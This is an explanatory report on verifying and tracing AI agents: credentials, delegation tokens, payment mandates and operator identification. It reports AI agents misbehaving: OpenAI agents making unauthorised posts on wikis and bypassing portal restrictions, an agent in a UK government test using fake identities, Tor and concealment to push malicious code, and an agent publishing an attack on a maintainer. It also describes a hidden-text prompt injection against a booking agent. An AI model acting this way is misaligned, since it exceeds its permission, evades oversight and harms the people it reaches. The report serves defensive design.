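### Phone numbers, documents and personhood credentials

Phone checks make it more expensive to open accounts in bulk, but they don't prevent it. The ticket broker that the FTC sued allegedly had banks of SIM cards to receive the verification codes. An ordinary operator can read the code out to the agent. Phone checks may also leave someone who shares a phone with family members unable to get an account.

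An identity document is stronger evidence that a real person is involved, but it reveals far more than a booking site needs. In October 2025, Discord said a breach at an outside company might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Requiring a document also excludes people who lack official proof of identity, about 850 million by a World Bank estimate.

A personhood credential is meant to prove that an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues described the idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person's phone can then prove mathematically to a website that it holds a valid credential, without showing which one. The phone uses a different pseudonym for each site, so a site can limit each person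 to one account, but two sites can't compare their records to find the people they have in common.

A personhood credential can't show who is using an account. A person could open the account with a credential and then let an agent take over, or lend the agent the credential to register with. The credential can still limit how many accounts each person opens. If Moltbook had required a credential and allowed one account per person, an operator with 1,000 agents could have registered only one of them. The limit would weaken if people rented out their credentials or collected several from different issuers.

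Personhood credentials could be very useful to a marketplace that mainly wants to stop one person from opening thousands of accounts, but a dating site couldn't rely on them to guarantee a human in every conversation.

### Privacy and control of the approved list

Behavioural detection requires a site to record how every visitor types and moves, including the people it wants to admit. The same records can expose an agent's user to attack. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used an agent's clicks, scrolling and timing to predict which of 14 AI models was driving it. Their classifier's F1 score reached 96% for the easiest model to identify. They warn that a hostile site could identify the model this way and choose an attack that works on it. The method did little better than chance when the agent software changed, so the risk is smaller for agents whose software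 the attacker hasn't studied.

A platform can reduce the intrusion on privacy by monitoring behaviour only on the registration page and deleting the detailed records once it has made a decision. It should also give people who fail an automatic check another way to register. Staffing a help desk costs money, but a few thousand false alarms also burden the people affected.

Signed requests reveal less about individuals, but they could give a lot of power to whoever keeps the list of approved agents. Cloudflare is the obvious candidate for that role. About 23% of websites used it in May 2026, according to figures that Fayolle and colleagues cite. It sells protection from bots, maintains a directory of verified bots and employs one of the specification's two authors. *web-bot-auth* notes that a separate draft for a registry of agents has authors from Cloudflare and Amazon. Amazon competes with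 some of the companies that would want their agents on such a list.

Supporters can reply that Web Bot Auth doesn't need a central list. Anyone with a web address can publish a key, and any site can check it without asking Cloudflare. Under the specification, each site also decides which agents to trust. South adds that strong authentication of agents will be needed to protect the open web from lockdown.

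This reply is right about the technology but too hopeful about how small sites will use it. A dentist's booking site won't assess hundreds of unfamiliar keys, so it will probably accept its security company's default list. The student who runs OpenClaw on a laptop could publish a key that no site recognises. Companies that keep such lists should publish their criteria, give reasons for a refusal and allow appeals. Sites could also let unfamiliar signed agents in with low limits, so that new providers could start to build a reputation.

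### Block, label, limit, charge or separate

Blocking is the simplest policy and makes sense when even one bad account could do serious harm. It is a poor response to a weak signal because people the detector wrongly flags lose access completely.

Labelling lets other users decide how to treat an agent. It works well for accounts that declare themselves, as on X and Reddit, but a person wrongly labelled as a machine has good reason to be angry. Labelling also doesn't reduce the load on the site's servers.

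A platform can apply a limit to every new account, so it doesn't have to decide which ones belong to agents. For example, a booking site could let new customers contact five venues a day. Most people would never notice, but an event organiser's agent would need 12 days to contact 60 venues. The organiser could ask for a higher limit and explain why. An operator with many accounts could still get around the limit unless the site also restricted how many accounts each person could open.

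Charging for sign-up makes bulk registration more expensive. A refundable $1 deposit is a small obstacle to one customer but ties up $5,000 for someone opening 5,000 accounts. But charging also excludes people who can't pay online. Some sites instead make the visitor's computer do a calculation before letting the visitor in. All six agents in Fayolle and colleagues' experiment got past such a defence, because a single calculation takes very little computing power. Cloudflare has a system that charges AI crawlers for access to pages, but a site can only charge crawlers it recognises.

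A separate entrance is a registration page or API for agents that identify themselves. The platform can ask for the operator's name and a human contact, then set limits suited to software. Fayolle and colleagues point out that a site may want to admit an agent booking a train ticket but keep other bots out. Building the entrance takes work, and agents will use it only if it gives them useful access.

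For most platforms, the best policy is probably to limit all new accounts and offer a separate sign-up route to agents that sign their requests. A signed agent could start with the same limits as a person and earn higher ones by behaving well. Undeclared agents would then gain little by pretending to be human, and wrongly flagging a person as an agent would do little harm. At a booking site with this policy, the organiser's agent could register and check prices immediately, but the site would still need evidence that the organiser had allowed a non-refundable $4,000 booking before accepting it.

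## Verifying that an agent acts with its operator's authority

Before accepting a non-refundable $4,000 booking from the organiser's agent, a booking site needs to know that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent acts for the organiser, and that the organiser has allowed this booking. A Web Bot Auth signature identifies only the agent's provider.

An agent that impersonates the organiser by using their login gives the site even less information. Under delegation, the agent has its own credentials, which also name the organiser, so the site can block the agent without blocking the organiser.

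People commonly give agents their passwords, according to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that draws on public comments. A company can give each of its own agents a separate account, but a shop has no such control over its customers' agents. NIST concludes that the secure method for consumers also has to be the easy one. That is hard to achieve, because pasting a password into a chat takes a few seconds.

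### OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens on which an app asks to use someone's calendar or contacts. It lets one service use a person's data at another without learning the person's password, even when the person is offline. Suppose a calendar service wants to read a traveller's bookings from an airline:

1. The calendar service sends the traveller to the airline's login page.
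2. The traveller logs in there and agrees that the calendar may read the bookings.
3. The airline gives the calendar service a token, a string of characters that represents this permission.
4. The calendar service presents the token whenever it wants the bookings, and the airline checks what the token covers and whether it has expired.

OAuth deals with permission, and an extension called OpenID Connect adds identity. When someone clicks "Sign in with Google" on a shop's website, Google acts as the OpenID provider. It checks who they are and sends the shop an ID token, a signed statement of who has logged in.

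South and colleagues proposed building agent delegation on these two standards in January 2025, because websites already have well-tested software for them. Their design uses three tokens:

- The operator's ID token comes from an OpenID provider, as in any ordinary login.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe what the agent can and can't do.
- The delegation token connects the operator to the agent and lists what the agent may do and until when. The operator signs it.

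The delegation token refers to the two ID tokens, for example by including a hash of each. A hash is a short code computed from a document's contents, so it no longer matches if anyone changes the document. This prevents anyone from attaching the organiser's permission to a different agent. The operator registers the agent with the OpenID provider, which could happen in the background when someone creates an agent at a company such as OpenAI.

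A site can also get both names from a single token. South describes an "on-behalf-of" token in which the "sub" (subject) field identifies the operator and a separate field, usually "act" (actor), identifies the agent. The booking site's log could then show that agent 4417 sent an enquiry for the organiser, instead of showing only the organiser's name.

None of this guarantees that the operator is who they claim to be. If the OpenID provider has checked only an email address, the site can confirm only that the mailbox's owner both logged in and authorised the agent. That is probably enough for a restaurant reservation but not for a bank loan.

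### A credential for the venue search

This is what a delegation credential for the venue search might contain, in plain words. The organiser's business is Maple Street Events.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The organiser, who signs the credential |
| Operator | Maple Street Events, identified by the attached ID token from its login provider |
| Agent | Agent 4417, identified by its own attached ID token |
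| Scope | Open one account per booking site, send price enquiries to listed venues, and book one room for 80 guests |
| Exclusions | No messages to homeowners, and no passing this permission to another agent |
| Limit | $2,500 in total, including tax and fees |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. on 18 December 2026 |
| Revocation address | A web address where sites can check whether the organiser has cancelled the credential |

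The scope is the hardest part to write. Ordinary software can enforce a rule about a particular account or an amount of money, but it can't reliably judge whether a message is "about finding a venue". An AI model can make that judgement, but South and colleagues consider models too unreliable to enforce permissions on their own. They suggest having a model translate the operator's instructions into exact rules, which the operator checks and ordinary software then enforces. If the organiser wrote "keep it around $2,500", for example, the model would have to propose an exact limit, and the organiser would have to notice whether it included the cleaning fee. South and colleagues left testing the accuracy of these translations to later work.

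### What the booking site would check

When the agent tries to register, it presents all three tokens. The site checks that the organiser's ID token comes from a login provider it trusts and that the signatures are valid. It should also make the agent prove that it holds its own secret key, so that someone who has copied the tokens can't use them. Then the site checks that the credential hasn't expired, uses the revocation address to check that it hasn't been revoked, and confirms that its scope includes opening an account. Even if the credential passes every check, the site's terms of service may forbid agents.

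If the site also requires a payment method at registration, the agent could use KYAPay, a protocol South describes for customers new to a service. It puts verified identity details and payment information into one token, so an agent can sign up and pay in a single step.

The agent next asks a listed venue for a price. This is within its scope, so the site passes on the message. The site would refuse to pass on a message to a homeowner, but the agent could still email the homeowner from an ordinary account, because a delegation credential restrains an agent only at services that check it, and email services don't.

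When the agent tries to book for $4,000, the site compares the price with the $2,500 limit and refuses. The agent can then ask the organiser for a higher limit. Under a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, the request would go to the organiser's phone, and the agent could do other work while it waits. A site that accepted the booking anyway would take a legal risk, since it could no longer claim it didn't know about the limit.

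One drawback is that the site learns the organiser's maximum. A venue that would have quoted $2,100 has little reason to do so once it knows the agent may spend $2,500. Verifiable Credentials, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, can help because they let an agent disclose only some of the facts in a credential. Supporting them would take sites more work, especially for cancellation, so South and colleagues expect many systems to combine them with OpenID Connect.

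### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with the same problem for purchases. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a shopper has authorised. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate is for the companies that handle the money.

Both types have an open and a closed form. According to AP2's overview, an open mandate records the user's limits before the agent has settled on a purchase, while a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. A user who is present at the checkout sees the final purchase and approves the closed mandates directly. In April 2026 Google added a mode for users who are away, explained in Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*. For the venue, it would work like this:

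1. The organiser approves an open checkout mandate for one room for 80 guests with free cancellation, and an open payment mandate for one card and at most $2,500. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. The agent finds a room for $2,300, and the venue signs a record of the exact offer.
3. The agent creates a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and signs them with its own secret key. Both contain a hash of the venue's offer, so neither works for a different offer.
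4. The venue checks the checkout mandates. The organiser's credential provider, the company that releases the payment details, checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token for this purchase only.
5. The venue and the payment processor return signed receipts.

A $4,000 booking would fail at step 4, when the credential provider compared the amount with the open mandate. The venue doesn't need to see the payment mandate, so it needn't learn the organiser's budget. The signed mandates and receipts also give everyone evidence in case of a dispute.

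AP2 covers only purchases, so a platform would still need a delegation credential or something like it to verify that an agent may open an account or write to 15 homeowners.

### Reserving money against a limit

A spending limit can fail even if every site checks it. Suppose the agent tries to book a $2,200 room, the site's confirmation doesn't arrive, and the agent books a $2,300 room on another site instead. Both prices are under the $2,500 limit, and neither site has a record of the other booking. If the first booking went through, the organiser has spent $4,500.

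AP2's *Flow Examples* forbid the agent to create overlapping mandates until it has received a receipt showing an error. That would prevent the double booking if the agent obeyed, but relying on this would be unwise because AP2 also treats agents as possible attackers. A credential provider that handles both payments can keep a running total, but the organiser may have cards with several providers.

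In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter method. They are executives of ChainIT, and the paper describes the company's own system. The system checks the agent's authority at every transaction instead of relying on a check made at login. It then reserves the amount against the agent's spending limit before anyone can pay. After that, it issues a single-use credential for that exact transaction, which expires within seconds or minutes.

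In the paper's example, an agent has $5,000 left of its monthly limit when two $4,000 payment requests arrive at the same time. The system processes them one at a time, so it reserves $4,000 for one request and refuses the other because only $1,000 remains. In the venue case, the $2,200 booking would leave $300, so the $2,300 booking would fail. If a payment times out, the system has to find out what happened to it before trying again.

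This solves a real problem, but every purchase has to go through the same ledger. Whoever runs the ledger could learn a lot about the operator's spending, and the agent couldn't pay for anything while the ledger was down. The paper's examples use invented companies and payments, so they explain the design but don't show how well it works in practice. Putting $2,500 on a prepaid card would be simpler for someone paying for a single venue.

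### Reused and cancelled credentials

An agent can use a credential twice by accident, for example when it repeats a request after a network fault. A thief who finds a credential in a log file can also use it deliberately. NIST warns that many tokens work for anyone who holds them and that people often leave tokens unprotected in log files.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, four eBay researchers (Lan, Kaul et al., 2026) used a simulated payment system to test whether valid AP2 mandates could be reused for the same purchase or redirected to other tasks or merchants. A checker that looked only at signatures and expiry times stopped none of these attacks. The researchers' own checker accepted each mandate only once and confirmed that the agent, task and merchant matched it. It stopped all the attacks and rejected no legitimate requests.

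The gap between 0% and 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the attacks exploited the absence of exactly the two checks that the improved version added. The speed is more informative. The added checks took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions per second, so a payment company can hardly object that they would slow down its customers. The experiment also predates the current version of AP2, which has defences against reuse.

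Cancelling a credential is harder than limiting it to one use, because the cancellation has to reach each site. Checking the revocation address before every action is the safest method, but it adds a delay and shows whoever runs that address where the agent is active. Many systems so reuse a recent answer for a while. If an agent sends ten enquiries a minute and a site refreshes its answer every 15 minutes, up to 150 enquiries could go out after the organiser cancels.

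Blackburn and colleagues vary the permitted delay with the risk. A small payment to a known payee can rely on a recent check, whereas a large or irreversible payment, or one to a new payee, requires a live check. South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. With a limit of 60 uses, the agent could send at most 60 enquiries, however slowly the cancellation spread. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets a login provider notify other services of a cancellation almost immediately, but only if those services have agreed to receive these notifications.

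Cancellation also affects only future actions. It can stop the next booking, but it doesn't release the organiser from one that a venue has already accepted.

### Agents that pass work to other agents

The organiser's agent might hand the price negotiations to a specialist agent run by another company. The specialist needs permission to ask for quotes but not to spend money, so it should receive a narrower credential than the one the organiser's agent holds. A venue that the specialist contacts should be able to trace its permission back to the organiser.

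An agent can get a more restricted token from a central server through the OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard. The server has a record of the tokens it has issued and can cancel them. Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent add restrictions without contacting anyone. Whoever receives the token can restrict it further but can't remove a restriction. Handovers are faster this way, but there may be no complete list of who holds a token, and South calls cancellation in such systems "largely unsolved".

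The mathematics behind these tokens guarantees that the specialist gets no more authority than the organiser's agent had, but the specialist may still get more than it needs. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent designs, point out that the narrower scope may be chosen by an AI model, which can choose badly. They also note that an agent further down the chain may keep working after the agent that delegated to it has changed its plan.

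Cancelling one link may not be enough either. In VERA, a design that Zhou and Zhang describe, an agent keeps its access as long as another valid chain of permission leads to it. If the organiser and a colleague had both authorised the same specialist, it would still have the colleague's permission after the organiser cancelled. That is reasonable in an office where several people share an agent, but it could surprise an organiser who thought they had stopped it.

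The credential for a one-off errand should probably forbid the agent to pass on its authority, as the venue credential does. The agent can still ask other agents for advice, but it has to present its own credential when it books.

### Permissions that people approve without reading

A technically sound credential can still give an agent far too much authority. Someone in a hurry may approve "manage your bookings" without realising that it includes cancelling next month's conference. Asking for approval more often can make this worse. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which criminals send login requests to a victim's phone until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop.

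South suggests setting general limits once and asking the operator only about unusual actions. In the ChainIT example, a purchasing agent can pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 at a time without asking, but a person has to approve any payment to a new supplier. Approving that payment doesn't raise the agent's limit for the next one. This approach suits a company that pays the same suppliers every month. The organiser has probably never paid any of these venues, so the agent would have to ask before booking, which is a small burden for a single purchase.

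The wording of the request matters too, because the organiser is much more likely to notice a problem in "Spend up to $2,500 on one room before 18 December" than in "manage your bookings".

The operator also has to give approval somewhere the agent can't reach. Otherwise, an agent working in the organiser's own browser could click "allow" on its own request. AP2 uses a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the user the mandate and records their consent. Aviv and colleagues assume that no language model runs this screen. A face scan on the organiser's phone would also be hard for the agent to supply.

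### When a misled agent has a valid credential

A purchase can pass all these checks even if the operator would never have wanted it. Suppose a venue hides text on its page telling agents that every other venue is closed for repairs. The agent believes the text and books a damp basement for $2,450. The signatures are genuine, the price is under the limit and the organiser did authorise a booking.

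Aviv and colleagues studied this weakness in the current version of AP2. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high in at least one type of system. Since no complete public AP2 system was available, they built their own and carried out five attacks that together covered all eight. In one of the eight threats, misleading content reaches the agent before anyone signs the mandates. In another, a mismatch between two agents' software silently switches off AP2's protections. Aviv and colleagues also describe agents that fill in missing limits instead of asking, so the user approves a broader mandate than intended.

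The attacks show that these weaknesses are real, but not how often criminals would succeed against a working payment company. The ratings are for systems with no added defences. Showing an agent misleading content before signing scored 7.2 out of 10, just above the threshold of 7 for a high rating, so even modest defences could move it into a lower band. Reusing a mandate was rated somewhat less serious, at 6.3 in a simple system and 6.7 in one with several agents.

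Spending limits still help a great deal, because hidden text that leads the agent to choose a bad venue can't make the credential provider release $4,000. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source that has the authority to permit something. A venue's page can supply the price, but nothing on it should be able to raise the budget. Keeping the limit in ordinary software outside the AI model enforces that distinction.

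The organiser can reduce the remaining risk by allowing only refundable bookings or by choosing five acceptable venues beforehand. The organiser should look at the venue before approving payment for a non-refundable booking. No credential can replace this check, which takes a minute or two.

The designs protect against different failures:

| Failure | Delegation credential | AP2, current version | Provable Authority |
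|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reuses a credential | Partly, if the agent must prove that it holds its key | Yes, a closed mandate works once | Yes, a payment credential works once |
| Cancellation spreads slowly | Partly, if sites ask the revocation address | Partly, because mandates expire | Mostly, through live checks on risky payments |
| Several purchases together exceed the limit | No, unless sites share a running total | Yes, if one company tracks the total | Yes, by reserving each amount |
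| An agent passes on its authority | It can forbid this | Only the named agent can sign | The operator's grant can forbid this |
| The operator approves too much | Partly, through exact rules that the operator reviews | Partly, through a trusted screen | Partly, by asking only about unusual payments |
| Someone misleads the agent | It limits the damage | It limits the damage | It limits the damage |

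### Standards work

Companies such as Microsoft and Okta already have their own products for managing agents' identities, and South warns that such products don't yet work together well. An agent might then need a different identity for each group of services, which would be a nuisance for developers and make security mistakes more likely.

In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced that its AuthZEN working group had approved two drafts that address parts of the problem. One covers how a system should handle an action that needs someone's approval first, as when the organiser's agent tries to spend $4,000. The other covers which tools an agent may use through the Model Context Protocol. Both are still drafts. The foundation also has a community group on AI and identity, but that group doesn't write protocols.

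NIST is at an earlier stage. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for only one task and how to issue and cancel its keys. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference session notice, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and is still taking more, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for superintelligence). It has yet to publish a draft project description. The project is meant to produce practical guidance for organisations that use agents, so it may be less helpful to a booking site dealing with strangers' agents.

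The FIDO Alliance, best known for standards that let people log in without passwords, may do more for consumers. It set up a working group on agents in April and is also developing specifications for agents' payments (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The payment work is starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends using OAuth 2.0 and related standards for agents instead of inventing new protocols. People from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other companies wrote the draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force. It is informational, so nobody would have to follow it, and it expires on 7 January 2027 unless they renew it.

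A small booking site won't support all of these. It will probably accept whatever its login provider and payment company include in their ordinary software, so those companies could settle on a method before the standards bodies finish their standards.

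## Tracing an agent to whoever runs it

A delegation credential identifies the operator in advance, but few agents have one yet. When an agent without one causes trouble, the platform or the recipient has to trace the operator from an account name, an email or a line in a server log. Finding someone who can stop the agent is often easier than finding the person accountable for what it did.

### An identifier for each running agent

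*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier. An instance is roughly one user's session, so two people using the same assistant have separate instances. In the simplest version, all instances of a system share one part of the identifier, and the rest is unique to each instance.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the ID also contain or link to other information, starting with a description of the system, a database of its past incidents and the IDs of related instances. Links between instances matter when an agent creates other agents. In one of their examples, a scammer's agent creates helpers through several companies and has them place calls. The telephone company records each helper's ID with the call, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

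A website or another agent that deals with an instance would receive the instance's ID, and auditors and regulators could get the ID from them or from records. Chan and colleagues would attach a user's identity to the ID only where the stakes are high, and perhaps show it only to government authorities. The provider could also keep a private database that links IDs to customer accounts. A website with a complaint would then give the provider the ID, and the provider would know which customer to contact.

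*AICID* (2026) describes a more open system, with a working prototype, for keeping records of AI systems that contribute to research. Each record should include at least the agent's name, its model and version, and the human operator linked to it. Naming the operator suits a scientific paper, where human authors are named anyway, better than it suits an everyday task such as finding a dentist.

An ID shows which agent did something and where to complain, but not what the operator has allowed, which is recorded in a delegation credential. An agent with a valid ID can still do something nobody authorised, and that is when the ID is most useful. But a site must be able to check who issued the ID, that nobody has altered it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Otherwise a spammer could copy someone else's ID and an innocent operator would get the blame. Chan and colleagues therefore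 warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

### How IDs compare with existing records

Several companies may already hold part of the answer:

| Record | Who has it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and server logs | The platform | Email address, times and network addresses | Covers one site, and the details may be false |
| Agent logs | The provider | Instructions, actions and the customer's account | Outsiders can't see them, and some agents have no host |
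| Payment record | A bank or payment company | The name behind a card or account | Exists only if somebody paid |
| Call record | The telephone company | The time of a call and the account that placed it | May not show that an agent was calling |
| AI ID | The provider and any service that received it | The same agent's activity at several services | An operator can use an agent without one |

Payment records are often the best way to find an operator's real name, because banks have to check who their customers are. They help only when the agent or its operator has bought something, and a forum that an agent has spammed usually has no payment to trace.

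In the scam example, Chan and colleagues concede that police could ask internet companies to trace network addresses instead, so IDs would mainly save time. The benefit is clearer when an agent misbehaves in several places. If it leaves 20 spam posts on each of five forums, each forum sees only a minor nuisance. A provider that receives five complaints about the same ID can see that the agent has posted 100 times and shut it down everywhere.

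### OpenAI's agents on other people's websites

On 24 May 2026, AI agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, according to a timeline by Willison. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents added roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, SiliconANGLE reported, and used the site to coordinate their work on research tasks. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

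Researchers from a group called Nightingale found the posts in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. Seetharaman and Satter described the group's evidence on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. About half the agents had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Most of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also visited the site repeatedly afterwards.

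No single clue was conclusive, because anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher" and Azure has many customers. Together, the clues made a good case for OpenAI's involvement, and OpenAI confirmed the incident by the next day (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

Other investigators soon found more than ten further sites. Satter and Seetharaman explained in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that many of these investigators searched for text identical to the posts on DseWiki, similar usernames, or work on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. One researcher counted 18 additional sites and Nightingale counted 23.

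The harm to these sites was mostly clutter and extra work. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that a high school teacher's chemistry wiki received close to 30 edits. Agents also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, leaving someone's access key for an FBI crime statistics service in a public log.

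The sites' owners learned of OpenAI's involvement late, if at all. People familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about DseWiki for weeks before the researchers published. On 9 September Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI still hadn't contacted him.

According to OpenAI's statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company treated its agents' attack on Hugging Face as a security incident, so it contacted Hugging Face immediately and told the public the next day. It classed the wiki activity as misalignment, or unintended model behavior, and thought it similar to examples it had already shared. That is a poor reason not to contact the site, because a wiki's owner needs to know about 17,000 unwanted posts however OpenAI classifies them. Constantin pointed out that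 an EU code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event.

OpenAI then notified many more organisations, reaching over 100 by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Some notices concerned information that may have been public anyway. Australian authorities learned in September that an agent had bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal in June. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records, which cost more than $500,000 a day, so tracing agents afterwards is expensive even for the company that ran them.

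The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its own sites and published a list of unapproved edits on 5 October (Greig, 2026, in *Wikimedia Foundation*). It also found failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. But the foundation said only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). If an organisation with its own security staff can't be certain who runs an agent, the owner of a small wiki has little chance of finding out without the provider's help.

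### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub. The agent created several fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. It also sent real people messages and files through a file-transfer service, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

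The people the agent approached had almost no way to find out who was responsible, because its accounts belonged to invented people and it used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. After someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Without needing to know who the operator was, a maintainer still refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

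AISI discovered the problem itself on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July, so real people had been exposed to it for up to three days.

AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no real-world harm from them. Before publishing its report, AISI notified GitHub, and the two organizations worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had interacted with.

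One agent had also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so one GitHub account could contain the work of several agents. AISI could tell the agents apart because it had a record of each run, but GitHub would have needed something like an ID for each instance.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent, which responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, according to Willison (2026).

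In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability". He could see the account and everything it had published, but not who ran it or whether that person had ordered the attack. The agent kept using GitHub, and he hoped someone would chart the times of day when the account was active, which might give clues to how it operated.

GitHub could do much more than Shambaugh. The blog's web address was on GitHub's hosting service, so GitHub could have suspended the account and the blog without identifying anyone. It presumably had an email address and network addresses for the account. GitHub's rules make a human responsible for each machine account, but a valid email address doesn't necessarily reveal who that human is.

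The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a later post on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, adds that the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

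The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why. Outsiders can't check much of this account, and Shambaugh still had no named person to hold responsible.

### What a platform or recipient should do

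Recipients of the iLands emails at least knew which company to complain to. When the source is less obvious, these steps give a platform or recipient the best chance of finding it:

1. Save the evidence before deleting anything. A platform should keep the account details, posts, network addresses and exact times. A recipient should keep the original email, because its headers record the route it took and a screenshot doesn't. Leave any suspicious files unopened.
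2. Identify the host and the provider. Public registers show which company holds a network address. A valid Web Bot Auth signature is stronger evidence of the provider, whereas an account name is only a lead.
3. Write to the host's abuse contact, the address it publishes for complaints, and to the provider if you can identify it. Include times, addresses and examples. Ask the company to stop the agent, keep its logs and forward the complaint to its customer.
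4. Suspend the account and cancel its access tokens, but keep its records. Look for linked accounts, and let the operator appeal in case the evidence points to the wrong person. A recipient can ask the platform to do this.
5. Notify other people the agent contacted, and explain what they should check. Don't wait until you know the operator's name.

The Nightingale researchers could rebuild DseWiki's deleted pages because the wiki had kept its edit history. Shambaugh had reason to want the originals because Ars Technica, a technology news site, had attributed quotations to him that he never wrote. The site later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

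Rules on liability aren't much use until the person running the agent is identified, and hosts often won't name a customer without a legal order. In the United States, someone with a good claim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the host disclose the name.

### Where tracing fails

These steps depend on some company having useful records. If someone runs OpenClaw and a downloaded AI model on a home computer, no provider has logs of what the agent did. The home's network address leads to an internet company, which knows who the subscriber is but will usually also want a legal order before naming them. If the agent uses Tor, the platform won't see that address.

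Chan and colleagues leave the details of IDs for privately run agents to later work. They suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use for secure connections. This would help honest operators use sites that require IDs. It would do less to identify dishonest operators, who could run their agents without IDs or use someone else's.

False registration details can be worse than none, because if an agent signs up under a real stranger's name, complaints about the agent go to that stranger, who is also a victim. A platform should therefore look for evidence that the named person controls the account, such as a matching payment, before telling anyone who the operator is. Even a correctly identified host may ignore a complaint. The platform can still suspend the account in all these cases, but the agent may come back under another name.

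### Anonymous speech and identity escrow

Shambaugh argues that journalism, hiring and law all depend on the assumption that people can trace actions to individuals. He warns that one person with a hundred agents could target thousands of people. That risk is a good reason for more traceability, but a rule that exposed every operator would also expose an employee who uses an agent to publish evidence of a company's wrongdoing.

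American law substantially protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set conditions for unmasking an anonymous writer online. The person suing must try to notify the writer, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for the claim. The judge then weighs that case against the writer's right to anonymity.

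Online communities can also do well without names. Bernstein, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues studied /b/, a popular discussion board on the website 4chan, and described it as successful even though it was almost entirely anonymous. But its users mostly exchanged playful images and links, so it is weak evidence about agents that email strangers.

Identity escrow is a compromise in which a third party holds the operator's identity and reveals it only under stated conditions. It could work like this:

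1. The operator proves their identity to an escrow holder, such as a non-profit that the platform trusts.
2. The holder issues a code for the agent. The platform sees the code and the holder's name, but not the operator's.
3. Someone with a complaint sends it to the holder with the code. The holder forwards it to the operator and sets a deadline for a reply.
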